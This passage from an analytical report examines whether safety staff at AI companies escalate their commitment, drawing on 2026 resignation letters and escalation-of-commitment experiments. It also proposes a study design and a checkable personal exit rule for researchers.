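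## Is there evidence that safety staff escalate their commitment?

No published study appears to have measured whether safety staff escalate their commitment. The only evidence is what some employees wrote when they left AI companies and what others did while they stayed, which suggests that working at such a company can distort a person's judgement of it. But most of those who spoke up did so by resigning or criticising their employer, so they are poor examples of escalation.

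### Zarkesh's letter

The most direct testimony is Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. They left after nearly two years, partly because they no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. They had doubts while they worked there, but they saw the full extent of their motivated reasoning (reasoning that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach) only after leaving.

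Zarkesh points out that Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals makes it awkward for employees to think well of OpenAI, because trusting a rival weakens the case for their own work. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, so they have a reason, perhaps one they don't notice, to keep thinking badly of the competition.

Suppose an employee rates from 0 to 10 how safely each company would behave if it led the field. The employee thinks Anthropic speeds up the race and must score at least 2 points higher than its rivals to make up for this.

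- At first: 7 − 4 = 3, so the work seems justified.
- After Anthropic breaks a promise: 5 − 4 = 1, so it doesn't.
- After the employee marks the rivals down: 5 − 2 = 3, so it seems justified again.

If Zarkesh is right, employees' opinion of rivals should fall after bad news about their own company, even when the news reveals nothing about the rivals. Researchers could test this with news of a security lapse inside Anthropic, but not with news that Anthropic dropped a promise because of competition, since that also reveals something about its competitors.

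The letter is better evidence of biased reasoning than of escalation, because Zarkesh had doubts and acted on them within two years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, Zarkesh was already calling Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while working there, but hadn't realised that the company's distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies. Zarkesh also didn't have a safety job, although Anthropic's mission was much of their reason for joining.

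### The other departures of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*. In his farewell letter, quoted by the trade publication VKTR, he wrote that he had often seen, in himself and in the organization, how difficult it is to "let our values govern our actions". That sounds like pressure to compromise, but Sharma gave few specifics. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he explained that he had just wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter.

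Other people left Anthropic around the same time for reasons that may have had nothing to do with safety. VKTR mentions Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who wanted to start something new, and Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who went to OpenAI. Someone who moves between frontier AI companies may have lost faith in an employer or received a better offer, but probably still believes that safety staff can do good inside such companies.

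Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a much clearer protest. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he thought neither company was acting responsibly. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon said OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Zarkesh, another former employee, described the same justification in November, but may have read Coxon's post first.

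Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". An employee who joined to gain influence but now stays for that reason has abandoned their original rationale for taking the job. It is also a weak argument for staying, because if one person's presence makes no difference, they could do something more useful elsewhere.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees failures, and that these failures are growing as its models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plants do. He wrote that his former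 colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next.

According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the failures Robinson mentioned, but not his claim that the company's culture keeps producing new ones. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Coxon or Zarkesh.

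### Was Robinson escalating before he left?

Besides the launch reports, Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his essay. Self-justification theory predicts that someone with so much to defend will insist the safeguards are working. Robinson said publicly that they weren't enough, which counts against a strong form of escalation.

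On the other hand, Robinson stayed for more than two years after OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, but this isn't clear evidence that he ignored an early warning. The break-up was bad news mainly for people who already worried about catastrophic risks, and he apparently wasn't one of them. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as doubting both AI's boosters and its prophets of doom when he joined in 2023. He decided only later that he couldn't rule out the catastrophic risks. An event that is negative feedback for one employee can be almost irrelevant to another, depending on what each expected when they joined.

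Josh Marshall, who wrote that article, suspects that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs many of its assumptions, and he thought he could hear some of them in the way Robinson talked. That is plausible, but if Robinson did absorb his colleagues' views, they may have made him more worried about AI, and he left anyway. So a person can come to think like their colleagues without becoming committed to the company's strategy.

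### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, and that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

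Neither Hubinger nor Marks is shutting out bad news about AI, but the question for safety staff is whether they have influence. If AI is very dangerous, safety work is more valuable wherever it happens, and speeding up the technology is worse. That doesn't help anyone work out whether their company listens to them. Hubinger and Marks could be right about the danger and still overestimate or underestimate what they achieve by staying.

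Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more informative. Finding such a plan is close to the purpose of Hubinger's job, so saying that Anthropic doesn't have one means admitting limited success so far. People who need to see their past work as a success don't usually volunteer that.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If investment in a company made people play down the danger, we would expect senior staff to be less concerned, since they have usually invested the most. But Marks's observation is one person's impression, and there are other possible explanations for it. The company may promote people who take the danger seriously, and senior staff may have seen more of the evidence.

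Criticising an employer in public is uncomfortable and partly withdraws commitment to it. But it could also make staying easier, by relieving guilt that would otherwise have driven the person to leave. These posts don't show which is true of Hubinger or Marks.

### Leavers have a choice to defend too

People who resign have also made a difficult and expensive decision, and they may want to believe it was right. Zarkesh became more convinced of their reservations after leaving, as the rationalization model described earlier predicts for someone who has just given up a good job. But Zarkesh also had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people who work on AI safety and people at other AI companies, and may have learned something from them. We can't tell from the letter which explanation is right, because the conversations and the need to justify leaving began at the same time.

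Zarkesh argues that biases are hard to spot among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them. That was true at Anthropic, and it could be true of the people Zarkesh has talked to since, though they came from enough different places that they disagreed about a lot.

The letter's tone makes it more credible. Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research and its work with politicians, and credits it with sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run and deciding to move many capabilities researchers to safety. Someone who only wanted to justify leaving would have little reason to mention any of this. But Zarkesh was writing to former colleagues, and a letter that gave Anthropic no credit would probably not have persuaded them.

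Some readers quoted by 爱范儿 raised a cruder objection to Robinson, complaining that employees of AI companies voice moral concerns only once their stock options have vested. One suggested that anybody who resigns on principle should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Others replied that in America only people with money can afford to speak freely, which doesn't make what they say false. That reply is the better argument about whether to believe Robinson, but the complaint has some merit on timing, because if people wait for their shares before speaking, the date of a resignation is poor evidence of when they lost confidence.

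A more basic problem is that resignation letters come only from people who left. The people most caught up in escalation would never notice it and would stay, so they would write no such letters. The letters can therefore show that motivated reasoning happens at these companies, but not how common it is or whether it keeps people there.

### The exchange under Carlsmith's post

People also disagree about how to interpret someone who has just joined. When Carlsmith explained his decision to work at Anthropic, one reader called his reasoning a rationalization. Others replied that he weighs the arguments differently.

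Whichever side is right, this wasn't escalation, because Carlsmith was explaining a new choice and the job hadn't yet had time to disappoint him. He could still have been rationalizing, by wanting the job first and finding the arguments afterwards. His openness about the objections doesn't rule this out, because a person can state an objection fairly and still give it too little weight. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments, the choosers also read the unfavourable reports, but they judged the evidence more favourably than the inheritors did.

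Calling a conclusion a rationalization implies that the person would have concluded something else without the motive. In most cases nobody can check this, but Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy working out and writing down his views on questions like these. A reader could look up how much weight he gave to the main arguments about AI companies before he had a job offer from one. His defenders are probably right if those weights stayed much the same, but the critic has a reasonable argument if they shifted in Anthropic's favor just as the offer arrived, without any new evidence.

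Even this comparison would miss a bias that he had all along. And the critic may have past choices to defend too.

### The rival explanations

Suppose safety staff really do tend to stay after bad news. Escalation is one explanation, but there are at least four others.

- **Equity.** People stay because leaving would cost them shares or income. This predicts that departures will bunch together just after shares vest, and that people will often lose confidence in the company long before they leave.
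- **Loyalty to colleagues.** People stay for their team, whatever they think of the strategy. They should leave when their friends do, or follow them to another employer.
- **Selective departure.** The people who lose confidence leave, so those who remain look more committed although none of them has become so.
- **Honest disagreement.** People who stay read the same evidence differently from outsiders, and did so before they joined. Bad news should change their minds as much as their original views imply, and so should good news.

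Equity, loyalty and selective departure each have some support as explanations, but equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and was willing to lose shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Loyalty and selective departure both fit what happened at OpenAI that year. Fortune (2024) named eight people who left after the two leaders of Superalignment resigned in May. They may have followed their leaders or reacted to the same bad news. Either way, the researchers who remained were no longer typical of those who had joined.

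Selective departure can produce some misleading numbers. Suppose 100 safety staff rate their influence, and half say 9 out of 10 while the other half say 5. The average is 7. After a setback everyone lowers their rating by one point, to 8 and 4, and 40 of the 50 doubters resign. The average among the 60 who remain is

(50 × 8 + 10 × 4) ÷ 60 = 7.3.

If the least confident staff leave after bad news, a survey of those who remain could show higher average confidence even though everyone became less confident. This would look like escalation, so a study has to follow individuals over time, including those who leave.

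Length of service is hard to interpret for the same reason. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. That could mean that people leave quickly, or that the company hired most of its staff recently and hardly anyone has left. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, which every explanation except selective departure would predict.

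Escalation, at least in the form that depends on having made the choice, makes three predictions that the rivals don't make, or don't make together:

- People who chose their employer should judge a setback more mildly than people who didn't choose it but were equally keen on it, had the same amount of equity and liked their colleagues just as much.
- They should do this for setbacks at their own company, but judge the same events normally when they happen elsewhere.
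- Their opinion of rival companies should fall after bad news about their own.

The phrase "equally keen" in the first prediction is there to rule out the preference account.

### A study that could tell them apart

A good study would start when people are hired. New employees would say how much influence they expect safety staff to have and estimate the chances of specific events over the next two years, such as the company delaying a release because of a safety objection. They would also rate the main rival companies. Researchers could later use these answers to tell whether an event was negative feedback for that person, which nobody can now establish for Robinson or Coxon.

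The study also needs people who didn't choose the company, such as employees of a smaller company that an AI company is buying. They would answer the same questions as soon as they hear about the deal, before the unhappiest of them leave. People whom managers move onto a project are a second comparison group. They chose the company but not the project, so they can only show whether choosing a project makes people defend it.

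Everyone would then rate how serious the same set of safety setbacks is, on a scale from 0 to 10. The descriptions would be realistic, and half would name the person's own employer while the other half named a rival, at random. The measure of escalation would be the difference between two gaps:

(choosers, own company − choosers, rival) − (acquired staff, own company − acquired staff, rival)

Suppose choosers rate the severity of a setback as 5 at their own company and 7 at a rival, while acquired staff rate it as 6 and 7. The difference between the two groups' gaps is (5 − 7) − (6 − 7) = −1. Both groups are more lenient toward their own employer, perhaps because they know more about it or own shares in it. Choosers are more lenient by one extra point, which still needs explaining.

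The next step would be to compare only people who gave similar answers at the start and held similar amounts of equity. If the extra point disappears, preference or money was the cause. If it remains for descriptions of setbacks but not of successes, self-justification is the best explanation. If it is just as large for successes, people probably favor whatever they chose, however it turns out, as the preregistered replication of Staw's experiment suggested. Some uncertainty would remain because a few questions on someone's first day can't measure their enthusiasm exactly, which was also a problem in the poker experiments.

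Size would be a serious obstacle. The responsibility effect in that replication was about 0.29 standard deviations. If the effect among safety staff is the same, an 80% chance of detecting even a simple difference between choosers and acquired staff requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.29² = 186 people in each group.

Few companies have acquired anything like 186 people who work on safety. Asking each person about several setbacks would help. With eight setbacks, and a correlation of 0.4 between one person's ratings, the number needed falls by a little over half:

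186 × (1 + 7 × 0.4) ÷ 8 = 88 people in each group.

The full comparison would need more people because a difference between two gaps is harder to detect than a single gap. The researchers would probably have to combine data from several companies and include employees outside safety.

Acquired employees aren't a perfect comparison either. They could have left when the deal went through, so staying was also a choice, and buyers often pay them to stay. It would help to record those payments and to compare people who had a realistic chance of another job with people who didn't, since the second group had less choice.

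The researchers should keep asking people the same questions after they leave. If leavers judge the old setbacks much more harshly within weeks of resigning, before they have learned anything new, they are probably justifying their departure. If their ratings change slowly as they talk to people outside, Zarkesh's account of a gradual change of perspective looks more convincing. The researchers would need to be independent of the companies and keep the answers confidential. Even then, some staff may be reluctant to talk to outsiders after the dismissals at OpenAI.

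## What helps people stop in time?

Researchers have tested several ways to help people stop, and most work less well than early results suggested. If-then plans, which people make before getting any bad news, have the most consistent support, though nearly all of it comes from one group of researchers. An employee can make such a plan alone, but only an employer can use some of the other remedies, such as giving the decision to a new manager.

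### Accountability for how people decide

Managers who are judged on a project's outcome have a reason to keep a failing one going, because it hasn't officially failed yet. In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested holding people accountable for how they made the decision instead. People who expected to explain their reasoning escalated less, while those who expected to answer for the outcome tended to escalate more.

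The finding hasn't replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, set out to test what happens when people are accountable for both process and outcome. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, but neither kind of accountability had any effect. They also found no effect in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability.

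Two failures by one team don't prove that accountability never works. It might, for example, make people weigh the evidence more fairly at first but change their actions only after several rounds of bad news. Still, a company that asks managers to document their reasoning shouldn't count on this to stop bad projects. An employee could promise to explain each year's decision to a friend, which takes little effort, but there is no good evidence that it works.

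### Handing the decision to somebody else

If people escalate because they chose the project, somebody who didn't choose it should find it easier to stop. In 1987, Staw and Jerry Ross therefore advised companies to replace managers partway through a project, or to have different people make the initial and later decisions. They also suggested telling the manager of a failing project that the original decision had been good at the time, so that stopping would feel less like a personal failure.

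Barton and colleagues tested both pieces of advice with the engineering firm's sales scenario described earlier, in which either the manager or a predecessor had approved the spending. Half of each group read that the decision showed good judgement, and the other half read that it showed poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The managers also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would continue.

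| Who approved the spending | Verdict on that decision | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The manager | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Overall, 50% of the original managers continued the project and 45% of their successors did, so handing it over made hardly any difference. It helped only when the original managers had been told their judgement was good. Managers who received this reassurance saw less risk in continuing, and more than twice as many of them continued.

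Barton and colleagues conclude that a company may do better to keep its original managers and be blunt with them about bad results. The last column of the table suggests a problem with that. Stopping saves the remaining $40,000, while continuing returns the whole $100,000 with probability p, so continuing is worthwhile when

p × $100,000 > $40,000, or p > 40%.

The successors' answers were almost exactly right on average but varied widely. The reassured managers would have accepted much worse odds, while the criticized ones would have turned down some good bets. Criticism seems to have made managers too cautious instead of too willing to bet. Staw and Ross pointed out that nobody wants to deliver bad news, so a company that blames people for bad results may also stop hearing about those results.

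*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) reports two more experiments on new decision-makers. According to FORRT, the first found no evidence of stability over time, so any advantage of a newcomer may not last. That would make sense, because a successor who approves another round of funding then has their own decision to defend.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2009 that a successor also doesn't help much if they already favoured the project. An AI company would therefore gain little by asking an executive who had always supported its strategy to review it. Someone who had doubts from the start would be a better choice, although that person may be biased against it.

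Splitting the decision can also change how people behave at the start. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which employees who expected a different superior to decide on later funding understated their project's costs more in the first request, because they had less to gain from a reputation for honest forecasts. This could cancel the benefit of having someone new review the project later.

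Employees can ask someone who turned down a similar job what they would do now, which is the closest they can come to handing a decision about their own career to a successor. The person they ask also has a past choice to defend.

### Planning ahead to reconsider

An if-then plan names a situation and what the person will do when it arises. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) tested whether such a plan could make people reconsider at the right moment. Participants pictured the plan and wrote it out three times: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!"

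In the first experiment, 83 people worked through a version of Staw's company case. Those who had made the plan and then got bad results gave their division 0.59 standard deviations less of the new money than the other three groups combined. But the researchers couldn't show that the plan made more difference after bad results than after good ones (p = 0.57). It may have made people less attached to their first choice regardless of the results.

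The other two experiments used an earlier form of the poker game described above, with real money. Among 63 students, those who had planned to deliberate followed the odds more closely and gave up bad hands sooner than those who had planned to decide "quickly and spontaneously". Nobody played without a plan, so the difference may have arisen only because planning to be hasty made students play worse.

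A third experiment, with 102 participants, added a group that had the goal of making money but no plan. The deliberators again followed the odds more closely than the hasty group, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The group without a plan fell between the two, and it did not differ significantly from the deliberators. Deliberators took an average of 3.37 seconds over each decision, about a fifth of a second longer than the 3.15 seconds taken by the group without a plan.

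Doerflinger and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Marlone Henderson, Peter Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen that compared two kinds of plan. Participants chose a strategy for answering knowledge questions and later received invented feedback on how well it was working. Some had planned to switch strategies if the feedback was disappointing, and others had planned to think about how the strategy had been going. After a poor overall score, those who had planned to switch did so even if their results had recently been improving, while those who had planned to reflect switched only if their results had recently been getting worse.

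A plan can also change people's perspective. In a 2015 experiment by Frank Wieber, Lukas Thürmer and Gollwitzer, groups playing city councillors repeatedly decided how much to spend on a troubled kindergarten project. Groups that had planned to judge the project as neutral observers, with no responsibility for earlier decisions, escalated less.

Gollwitzer worked on all of these studies, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the plans take only a few minutes to make and don't require anyone's permission. A safety researcher could write, "If the company overrides my team's advice on a release, I will reconsider this job as though someone else had chosen it."

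### Changing how the choice looks

Feldman and Wong's result on active choices, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, compares two opposite descriptions of the decision. One presents stopping as the action and continuing as doing nothing, and the other does the reverse. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the first description would help people stop more than a neutral one would. Two of the four experiments also included a neutral description, and the table shows how willing people were to continue, from 0 to 100, when they first decided.

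| Participants | Continuing is the action | Neutral | Stopping is the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 Americans online | 50 | 42 | 39 |
| 229 students in Hong Kong | 54 | 42 | 47 |

Describing stopping as the action made no reliable difference compared with the neutral version. Most people who read the neutral version already thought stopping required them to act. There is clearer evidence that people are more willing to continue when continuing is described as the action, so the practical advice is to avoid describing it that way.

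That advice is awkward for anyone who wants employees to recommit actively each year, or for an employer considering one-year contracts, because signing a new contract after a bad year might feel like doing something about the problem. However, all four experiments used the same imaginary radar project, and Feldman and Wong warn against strong conclusions until others have tested different situations.

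A second approach is to change people's motives. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* (Molden and Hui, 2011) points out that the usual remedies, outside oversight and divided responsibility, are expensive and have side effects. According to a review of earlier research in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026), Molden and Hui's alternative was to get people to focus on ideals and possible gains instead of duties and possible losses. In two experiments with 238 people, those who focused on gains escalated less than those who focused on losses and those with no particular focus.

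An employee could use this by asking what they most want to achieve in the next five years, and where they could best do it, before asking whether the past five were a waste. This might not suit everyone, though. Nickel and colleagues also cite experiments in which being close to the end of a project made people who focus on gains escalate more. Such people could include researchers who expect the decisive AI systems soon.

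Presenting outcomes as gains doesn't always help. *Framing and self-responsibility modulate brain activities in decision escalation* reports that people escalated more when the possible outcomes appeared as gains than when they appeared as losses. The poker players in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* did the opposite. Neither finding directly contradicts Molden and Hui's, because they changed what people were trying to achieve, not how the experimenter described the results. An employer couldn't safely choose a wording based on this evidence.

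### After stopping too early or too late

People's earlier mistakes can also affect their next decision. Nickel and colleagues asked 126 managers to imagine running product development at a car-parts supplier. The company had spent €15.68 million on an airbag sensor and needed another €3 million to launch it, but the project was forecast to miss all three of the company's targets. Half of the managers read that they had previously backed a brake sensor that failed. The rest read that they had advised against launching a brake sensor, and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar one.

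Managers who had been too cautious before were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by 1.18 points on an 11-point scale, or about 0.36 standard deviations. In a second experiment, 176 managers made the earlier decision themselves and then learned that it had been wrong. The difference was in the same direction but smaller, at about 0.26 standard deviations. Those who had continued the first project became less willing to continue the second.

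Neither experiment included managers who had made no earlier mistake, so we can't tell whether stopping too early makes people persist longer the next time, persisting too long makes them stop sooner, or both. Nickel and colleagues expected regret to explain the difference, but it did so only for some people. Managers with an unusually strong focus on gains, for instance, expected more regret from stopping if they had once stopped too early, which is another reason to be careful with Molden and Hui's remedy.

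A safety researcher who stayed too long at one AI company might therefore leave the next one too soon, and someone who quit just before a company changed course might stay too long at another. Both can correct for this a little by asking whether the new employer resembles the old one. Employers can do less, since they rarely know which past decisions their staff regret.

### Carlsmith's conditions for leaving

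Before Joe Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he considered what might make him leave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that the company would have to approve what he published about his own work, but that he could otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he ended up unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

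He thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere. If he decided that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up" and go. His conditions for leaving are of little use without his plan, mentioned earlier, to make sure he could afford to go.

| Carlsmith's condition | Who could check it? | What would make it easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too little freedom or time to write | Anyone can count his essays, but only he knows what he decided not to write | A yearly minimum, and a private list of pieces he dropped or softened |
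| Better work elsewhere | Only he can make the full comparison | A date each year for comparing the job with one specific alternative |
| Joining was a mistake | Only he can, and the job may influence his judgement | A list, written beforehand, of events that would change his mind |
| Leaving stays affordable | He or a financial adviser can | A number of months he could live without salary or company shares |

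None of the four conditions has a date or a threshold. The writing condition comes closest to being observable, because his essays are public and those he wrote before he joined provide a clear baseline. But a fall in output could mean he was busy or had less to say, and he mentioned informal pressure as a risk even under the agreed rules.

Carlsmith left some of this open because he didn't want to rule out in advance learning things that would bring his views closer to his new colleagues', and he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is fair, since he expected to learn a great deal inside the company. But if he came to judge the company's record too favourably, he probably wouldn't notice. Setting a date to review that record would make sure he looked at it and still leave him free to change his mind.

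He also said he would spend only so much energy on reopening the question. A yearly review date would help him, because someone who reviews the decision every November can stop worrying about it for the rest of the year.

### An exit rule that somebody could check

Suppose a researcher joined an AI company to influence how carefully it releases its models. They could write the following rule while things are still going well:

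1. Keep a dated list of written safety recommendations that would delay a release or cost a team computing power.
2. Count a recommendation as rejected if the company went ahead on schedule without the change.
3. On 1 December 2028, look at the last six. If the company rejected four or more, resign by 1 March 2029.
4. If there are fewer than six, start applying for other jobs.
5. Until then, keep enough savings outside company shares to live on for six months.
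6. Give a copy to a friend outside the company, who will ask for the count on the day.

The rule counts only recommendations that require the company to give something up, because accepting easy advice is weak evidence of the researcher's influence. The fourth step is needed because a company that rarely asks for difficult advice isn't giving the researcher much influence. The friend needs to know only a number, so the researcher doesn't have to reveal anything confidential. The friend should be someone outside the team, because in experiments that Nickel and colleagues cite, recommendations from a team made people more likely to persist with losing projects.

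An employer could make such rules much easier to use by replying in writing to every serious safety recommendation. That would also give managers a record of how often they reject one.

### When a rule forces people out too early

The main objection to a fixed rule is that it can make someone leave a job they should have kept. The size of this risk depends on the threshold. Suppose the company rejects advice as often as in the earlier worked example (with probability 0.3 if the researcher's influence is large and 0.7 if it is small), and that the six decisions are independent. The chance that a researcher with large influence will have to leave under the four-of-six rule is

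15 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7² + 6 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7 + 0.3⁶ = 0.07.

The last column below also uses that example's starting odds and values, so leaving wrongly costs 7 a year and staying wrongly costs 2.

| Leave if the company rejects at least | Leaves despite large influence | Leaves when influence is small | Average yearly loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 26% | 93% | 0.97 |
| 4 of 6 | 7% | 74% | 0.50 |
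| 5 of 6 | 1% | 42% | 0.62 |

Four is the best threshold with these numbers, but people who value the job differently should choose a different one. With the other values considered earlier, it falls to three if a year with small influence is worth −5 and rises to five if a year with large influence is worth 50. Two researchers at the same company could reasonably write different rules, and each could still check their own.

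The rule can also go wrong if the six decisions aren't independent. One hostile manager could have rejected them all, and if that manager left in November 2028, a researcher following the rule would quit just as things were about to improve. Henderson and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they had planned to switch, ignoring signs of recovery. Counting decisions also gives a week's delay to a minor product the same weight as the release of a dangerous model.

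The researcher could plan to review the job on that date rather than resign. A review can take account of the manager's departure, but it also gives someone who wants to stay a chance to explain the rejections away. As a compromise, the rule could allow one six-month postponement, but only for a kind of change specified in advance, such as a new person in charge of releases. The friend would have to agree that the change had happened. If the company then rejected the next costly recommendation too, the researcher would have to resign.
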